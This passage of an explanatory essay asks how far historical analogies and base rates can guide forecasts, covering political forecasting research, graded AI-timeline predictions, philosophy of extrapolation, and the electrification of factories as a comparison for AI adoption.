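The method also depends on how the administrator describes the target. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". People asked for cases similar to an "alarm" will tend to think of false alarms, while those asked for earlier scientific warnings about pollution might think of lead in petrol. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution disturbingly flawed.

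### How people choose their analogies

Green and Armstrong suspected that people left to themselves stop looking once they find a case that supports their forecast. They give the example of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved. The agency relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable site, although the port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

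Irrelevant details can also influence the choice. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, both reminders of the Second World War. In the other, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

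Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention, even though the name of a hall has no bearing on whether to defend a country. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of the influence. Many Americans had learned from Munich, the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, that aggression should be resisted, and from Vietnam that the country should stay out of foreign conflicts.

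Students lose nothing by giving bad advice, so the experiment can't show that analogies influence governments. Sceptics think that leaders decide for other reasons and mention history afterwards to persuade the public. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) tested this view on the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and to send large numbers of ground troops to the South.

Khong looked at what officials said in private, where they had less need to persuade voters. They repeatedly brought up the Korean War, in which American troops had saved South Korea from a communist invasion but had also provoked China into fighting. At a meeting in July 1965, the diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge compared staying out of Vietnam to Munich.

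He also asked whether the analogies could explain why officials chose one way of opposing communism over others. The Korean analogy, unlike a general wish to stop communism, explains why President Johnson preferred gradual bombing to an immediate heavy attack. It implied that the United States should intervene but avoid anything that might bring China into the war.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that analogies influenced the decision and weren't only used to justify it. Officials may also have used analogies in private to persuade one another, and they could have feared China without ever thinking about Korea. Historians can't test the effect of analogies on the Johnson administration as Gilovich did in his research, by changing the analogy and keeping everything else the same.

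The Korean analogy was also a poor guide to the outcome. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed out its weaknesses in October 1964. South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion across a border, whereas South Vietnam had weak governments and a rebellion inside the country. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better comparison. His colleagues examined the French comparison closely and found reasons to reject it, but they were much less critical of the Korean one.

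Khong concluded that policymakers often choose analogies for superficial similarities. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, uses Khong's account to explain why the Obama administration favoured Vietnam as a comparison for Afghanistan. Officials had misjudged the Vietnam War by comparing it to Korea, and by Obama's presidency Vietnam had become the standard comparison.

### Experts with one big theory

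The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured the accuracy of political forecasts on a much larger scale. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on about 28,000 forecasts made from the 1980s to 2003 by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They usually gave probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at about the same rate.

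The forecasters' probabilities were often far too extreme. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" failed to happen.

Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between two styles of thinking, which he named after Isaiah Berlin's essay on the hedgehog and the fox. Hedgehogs explain as much as possible with one big theory, while foxes combine ideas from several sources and expect exceptions. Foxes did moderately better than chance. Hedgehogs did worse than foxes and especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. Neither group clearly outperformed simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue.

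Foxes were also more likely to note where a tempting analogy didn't fit. That agrees with Green and Armstrong's finding that experts who listed several cases did better than those who listed one. But neither study shows that a hedgehog could improve simply by listing more cases.

This counts against endpoint forecasters, who often rely on one theory and make long-range forecasts in their own field. But most of Tetlock's questions were about the next few years. A theory that gets the next election wrong could still be right about the next century, and his data don't measure how often that happens.

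He also studied what experts do after a forecast fails. Suppose that someone had forecast that Quebec would leave Canada. In a referendum in 1995, voters rejected independence by 50.6 per cent to 49.4. The forecaster could reply in several ways:

- Quebec nearly left, so the forecast was almost right.
- An unforeseeable event changed the result.
- The theory applied only under conditions that were not met.
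- The forecast was right but early, and Quebec will leave later.

Any of these replies may be true. Someone who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse by 1990 was right but early. But the experts used the replies selectively. They often said that the outcome had nearly been different when their forecasts failed, but rarely said so when their forecasts succeeded. When Tetlock gave partial credit for replies like these, the gap between hedgehogs and foxes narrowed, but only very generous credit closed it.

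For a forecaster who predicts an endpoint but gives no date, the most useful defence is that the forecast was "right but early". Tetlock tested whether experts learned from their mistakes by asking some of them in advance how likely each outcome would be if their own theory was true and if a rival theory was true. Bayes' theorem then gives how much a failed forecast should lower their confidence. After failures, foxes lowered their confidence by a good part of that amount, and hedgehogs hardly lowered theirs at all.

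### The choice of reference class

A forecaster can avoid relying on one favourite analogy by using a base rate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. In the version Green and Armstrong repeat, the members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague about similar teams. The colleague said that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project eventually took eight years.

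The colleague had expected much the same as everyone else until Kahneman asked him about other teams. He had an obvious reference class because many groups had written curricula. But nobody has developed an AI as capable as people, so forecasters have no successes to count, and some count the years without success instead.

Suppose that success has the same unknown chance of coming in every year, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After *n* years without success, the probability that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The probability that the next ten years all fail is

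(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + 10)/(*n* + 11) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 11),

because everything else cancels. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/(*n* + 11).

The answer depends on when we start counting. AI research got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Its current methods became dominant after 2012, when a large neural network won an image-recognition contest, and they reached the wider public with ChatGPT in 2022. The last column of the table uses a more sceptical prior than the uniform one, with a 1 per cent chance of success in the first year. The formula is then 10/(*n* + 109).

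| Start of the count | Years without success by 2026 | Chance in the next ten years, uniform prior | Chance in the next ten years, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 6% |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 8% |
| 2022 | 4 | 67% | 9% |

With a uniform prior, moving the start year from 1956 to 2012 more than triples the chance, even though the facts about AI are the same. Someone who restarts the count after every breakthrough can keep the forecast high. With the sceptical prior, the start year makes little difference, but the result then depends mostly on the prior. The uniform prior is also hard to defend for 1956, since it would have given a 91 per cent chance of success by 1966.

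Counting years may be a mistake, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If research effort doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain about as much effort as the whole period since 1956. A forecaster who keeps the uniform prior but counts effort instead of years gets a chance of about 50 per cent instead of 12.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

None of these calculations can be checked against the endpoint yet, but many AI forecasts also include predictions for the next year or two. Kokotajlo and colleagues put enough dates and figures into *AI 2027* for people to grade it. Their own group, the AI Futures Project, did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

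The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen only from 72 per cent to 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, not to the predicted 85 per cent.

At 65 per cent of the pace, the take-off that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027. Revising the date this way resembles the "right but early" defence, but it is more honest because people can check the new date. It still assumes that events are following the course the scenario describes and that only their speed is in doubt.

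In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had also removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the group's models before publication and thought the timeline too fast. After a year, FutureSearch found that many specific predictions were close to what had happened.

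A grade below 100 per cent is also roughly what the authors should have expected. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their medians (the dates they thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after) were somewhat later.

Those medians have moved a lot. Kokotajlo's forecasts got later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group shortened its timelines again late in the year. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but it also shows how uncertain each date was.

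Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Most of them expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2040.

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
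| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

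Forecasters with less interest in AI have generally predicted even slower progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records on political questions) gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

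The researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast of when AI might become transformative was too slow because of a bad comparison. She based the forecast partly on how quickly software was getting more efficient. Scott Alexander wrote in a retrospective, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that she assumed about 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200. Her estimate came mainly from one image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains. Over five years, efficiency would increase about 4-fold at the rate she assumed and 243-fold at 200 per cent a year.

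Other forecasts have expected change too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions. By August 2026, five had been settled, and only the one about a mathematics medal had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

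In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts expected somewhat slower progress, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress. Things that company heads expected within six months took six to eighteen months. The Ledger's results don't contradict these findings, because it deliberately collects the loudest predictions.

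Whether a forecast was too fast or too slow can also depend on the measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than *AI 2027* projected. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, so a forecaster could predict the scores correctly and still overestimate what the same systems do in an office.

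Forecasters have done worst on politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of the technical claims in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has apparently not happened, and its authors call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict capabilities by extending steady trends, and politics has few such trends. A claim that no government will stop superintelligent AI is a political forecast, so a forecaster's good record on benchmarks is little reason to trust it.

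## When does a lesson from the past apply to a new case?

Forecasters who predicted AI benchmarks well were much worse at predicting politics. A finding about the past can likewise fail in a new case. Transfer is the valid application of a finding from a source case to a target case. Medical researchers rely on transfer whenever they test a substance on animals to learn what it does to people, and philosophers have studied this research to find out what makes transfer succeed.

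### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a substance causes cancer in rats and we want to know whether it also causes cancer in humans. Rats and humans differ in many ways, so we should check that the substance acts the same way in both. But if we trace every step from the substance to the cancer in humans, we will know that it causes cancer in humans without needing the evidence from rats.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) explains that a useful method has to work with partial information about the target, too little to answer the question without the source.

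Steel's solution is to work out the mechanism in the source case and then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce in stored food. It causes liver cancer in several kinds of animal. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them were infected with hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Khosrowi represents the mechanism in animals as a chain:

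exposure → X → A → Z → B → E → cancer.

Suppose animals and humans are most likely to differ at Z and E, and any effect of the poison has to pass through E. If researchers find that exposure changes E in humans too, they don't need to compare the four stages before it. Either those stages work alike in both species, or the differences don't stop the effect. The researchers still need the animal study for the last step, from E to cancer. Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts that the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle.

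The conclusion this method supports is also modest. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that some people may have a "disrupting factor" that blocks the mechanism. If some people lack this factor, and the poison has no opposing protective effect, we can conclude that it raises the risk of cancer in humans, but not that it raises the risk by as much as in rats.

Khosrowi thinks the method is much weaker for predicting the effect of something nobody has tried in the target. Suppose free mosquito nets reduced malaria in one country, and a government wants to know whether they would in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and some people use them for fishing instead. If nobody in the second country has ever had a net, its statistics contain no information about how people there would use one. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes,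 or ask people what they would do with a net. These checks are weaker evidence than a trial, but they are better than assuming the two countries are alike.

Someone forecasting an endpoint such as full automation can observe only the early stages of the chain of events that would lead to it. Aflatoxin researchers could look near the end of their chain because people had already eaten the poison and fallen ill.

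### What makes an analogy good

A similarity between two cases can weaken an analogy, so counting similarities is not a reliable way to judge one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But the analogy gives better support for life on ancient Mars, because cold is an obstacle to life and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it.

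In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy:

1. The source and the target share observable features.
2. In the source, those features are causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and we have no strong reason to deny a similar connection in the target.
3. The target is not known to lack anything essential to how the source works.

Under the last condition, physicists had to stop treating heat as a fluid once they discovered that heat can turn into mechanical work, because a fluid, unlike heat, keeps its total quantity as it flows.

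Hesse's conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested testing whether it would attract lightning too. It did, although he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points.

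Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, therefore sets a broader requirement. A person who argues by analogy must state how the shared features are linked to the outcome in the source, whether by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. There must also be no critical difference that would stop the same kind of link from holding in the target. In Leontief's argument about horses and workers, the link is that employers replace an input when a machine does its job more cheaply. A critic can then look for differences that could affect this link, such as workers' ability to vote for a government that taxes the machines.

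John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no set of general conditions will separate good analogies from bad ones. Physicists inferred that light needs a medium to travel through because sound and water waves do. The argument satisfied the usual requirement of a causal link, but its conclusion was false.

Norton thinks that each good inference depends on a particular fact about the cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright part, as sunlit mountain peaks do at dawn on earth. He was justified in concluding that the moon has mountains because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows there as it does here. He could have compared the moon just as well with any other lit, uneven object.

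If Norton is right, we should respond to a doubtful analogy by investigating the facts. Engineers do this with the Reynolds analogy, which uses the friction on a fluid flowing through a pipe to estimate how fast the fluid loses heat. Measurements showed that the estimate is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for fluids that flow smoothly, a limit engineers could not have found by comparing heat and friction in general terms.

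Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule, but he objects that the fact Norton asks for is often what researchers are trying to discover. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the light from hydrogen to the sound of a tuning fork, and so looked for whole-number ratios between its frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, and atoms turned out not to. Bartha thinks the idea was still worth testing, whereas on Norton's account the physicists had no justification for it.

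Bartha's conditions help us decide whether an analogy deserves investigation. For a forecast that people intend to act on, Norton's stricter demand seems right, because a forecaster who can't name a fact about the target that supports the inference has only a hypothesis. The case studies in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* also suggest that inferences from animals to humans are more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

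### Four questions for a historical analogy

For a forecast based on history, most of this advice reduces to four questions:

1. What caused the outcome in the source case?
2. Is the same cause at work in the target?
3. What could block it there?
4. Does the target lie outside the range of past cases?

As with Skocpol's revolutions, the cause is often hard to establish. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Wang (2026) suggests examining the outcome in detail for traces that the proposed cause should have left and other causes would not have.

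A lesson from the past may not apply if something in the new case blocks the expected outcome. In Marx's Roman example, Rome had landless people and rich men who could have hired them, but it also had slaves. A lesson can also fail outside the range of past observations. In the case of the demographic transition, demographers had good evidence that fertility would fall towards replacement level, but almost none about what would happen below it.

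The history of electric power in factories is a useful case for these questions because people have used it to forecast the effects of computers and, later, of AI.

### How factories electrified

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, responded in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. History News Network reports that electric light bulbs had been available since 1879, but by 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

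Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share took about twenty more years to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Leather belts connected these to the machines below, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Owners often built several storeys around the engine and ran belts through holes in the floors.

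At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter factories on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. David argued that most of the benefit came from this redesign. The table shows output per hour and output per unit of capital, calculated from Devine's figures, with 1899 set to 100.

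| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1919 | About 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28 per cent in twenty years and then by 72 per cent in ten. Output per unit of capital, after falling for decades, rose by about half in the 1920s, which is the kind of detailed trace that Wang recommends looking for. Cheaper power alone would mainly have reduced fuel bills, whereas a better layout should let the same machines and buildings produce more. Productivity growth also sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

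Electricity wasn't the only such cause, however. Mass-production methods were spreading, and new limits on immigration gave employers a reason to use less labour. David estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

It also isn't obvious why electrification took so long. Owners' reluctance to scrap working steam equipment must be part of the answer, but Devine's figures show that it can't be all of it. The total power driving factory machinery tripled between 1899 and 1919, so at least two thirds of the capacity in use in 1919 had been added since 1899, yet only about half of the 1919 total was electric. Owners must therefore have kept installing a good deal of new equipment that wasn't electric, even when they had no working steam engine to scrap. Electricity was still expensive in many places, and few engineers knew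 how to design a factory around it.

David's comparison of computers to dynamos worked well as a forecast. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to nearly 3 per cent a year, and economists attributed much of the increase to information technology. But the boom lasted only about a decade. David had warned against taking the parallel too literally, because the two technologies differ.

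### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied David's history to AI in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its effects will depend on how institutions adopt it. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect that spread to take decades, even if methods improve quickly.

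Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification to support their argument about the spread of products. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had changed their buildings, the organisation of work, and the way they hired and trained people, and they could learn to do this only by experimenting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to need a similar period of experimentation with AI.

Part of what slowed the spread of electricity is clearly present with AI. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals resembles the mill at Taftville, which connected a new motor to its old shafts. Other parts are weaker or missing. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI, and they can rent AI by the month, so they don't have to wait for an engine to wear out or a power station to open. If those delays accounted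 for much of the forty years, AI should spread faster than electricity did.

Critics of the essay point to a difference that could matter much more. A sufficiently capable AI might plan its own introduction, write the software it needs and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't work out how to rearrange a factory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI systems would spread very quickly if they were like human workers, because they could read a company's messages and documents within minutes and share skills with one another at once. He took slow adoption as a sign that the systems of the time still lacked important abilities, and thought that people who blamed it on the time technology takes to spread were making excuses for the systems.

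In Steel's terms, such an AI would be a "structure-altering" intervention, one that changes the mechanism itself. Russo relates this to a well-known criticism of economic models, that a policy can change how people make decisions and so invalidate the figures its designers relied on. The electrification record shows how long managers and engineers took to learn to use a new kind of power, but no technology in that record could do part of the learning, so it can't show how long learning takes with one that can.

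Some things would still slow the process down. An AI could design a new procedure for a hospital in an afternoon, but the hospital would still have to test it, satisfy regulators and insurers, and persuade the doctors. Much of what an experienced employee knows also isn't written down. The reply shows that the analogy may fail for more capable AI, but not how fast such AI would spread.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree mainly about how soon such a system will exist, and the history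 of the dynamo provides no evidence on that question.

### Adoption and output in 2026

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, or about 6 percentage points a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). By comparison, the electric motor's share of factory power rose by a little over 2 points a year between 1899 and 1919.

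The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI is spreading almost three times as fast. The Census figure counts a firm as a user even if AI does only a small part of its work, while the figure for motors measures how much of the work electricity did. If we counted every factory with at least one motor, the share for 1899 would probably be well above 5 per cent. For a fair comparison, we would need to know what share of firms' work AI does, which the Census question doesn't measure.

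Measures of benefit have risen less than measures of use. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. These are managers' own reports, and a small effect on earnings is hard to detect, but the pattern resembles the early years of electrification.

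The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang is more informative because it follows the work through several stages. It found that coding activity rose much more than software releases. At the upper estimate of the rise in activity, programmers produced fewer than half as many releases per unit of activity as before. MIT Sloan's article on the study adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Steel's advice to check late stages applies here, because an effect that looks large early on may have disappeared by then. The cause of the loss is less clear. Testing, approval and design may not have kept up with the coding, in which case companies could recover much of the gain by reorganising, as factory owners did. But people have limited time to use new software. If that is why downloads did not rise, a better-organised company would produce more programs that few people want. Some of the extra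 code may also have improved existing products without leading to a new release.

Narayanan and Kapoor can cite all these figures as evidence that organisations adapt slowly, and Patel can cite them as evidence that the AI systems aren't yet good enough. More data on average adoption won't show which explanation is right because, as Russo observes, different mechanisms can produce the same statistics.

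A better test would compare what new and old companies gain from the same AI system. If the obstacle is organisation, companies that start out with AI should gain much more than companies with established procedures, as new factories could gain more from electric motors than old ones. If the obstacle is the AI's ability, both should gain little until a better system arrives, and then both should gain quickly. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that founders choose work that AI already does well.

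Critics who expect AI to reorganise companies can also predict that, as the systems improve, less time will pass between a new system's release and a measurable rise in a company's output. Anthropic is an early place to look for this because its staff know the technology well. It had found no sustained doubling of its own pace.

### Why the pace doesn't settle the endpoint

If an AI able to do every job existed in 2030 and companies took forty years to reorganise around it, full automation would arrive in 2070. If no such AI is ever built, full automation won't arrive, however quickly companies adopt the AI they have. The history of the dynamo is relevant to how long companies take to reorganise, but not to whether such an AI will exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is therefore good evidence against assuming that a new capability will transform the economy within months, but weak evidence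 against the claim that full automation will come eventually.

A defender of human labour might also argue from this history that because electrification didn't empty the factories of workers, AI may not either. American manufacturing output grew almost ninefold between 1899 and 1953, yet hours worked in manufacturing still grew about two and a half times, according to Devine's figures.

Whether that lesson applies to AI depends on why people kept their jobs. One reason is that demand for manufactured goods grew enormously. Another is that a motor only turned the machine, so somebody still had to feed it, watch it and decide what to do when something went wrong. To apply the lesson to AI, we would need to know that people will remain just as necessary when machines can do more of the watching and deciding. But that is the conclusion we wanted to draw from the analogy, so the argument is circular,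 like the extrapolator's.

Steel's method partly solves this problem by letting us concentrate on the stage where AI is most likely to differ from the motor. Researchers can count how often people have to step in when an AI does a long piece of work, and check whether the number falls with each new system. If it stops falling, the comparison with electricity becomes stronger. If it keeps falling towards zero across many kinds of work, factories' continued hiring after 1899 will be a poor guide to what employers do next.
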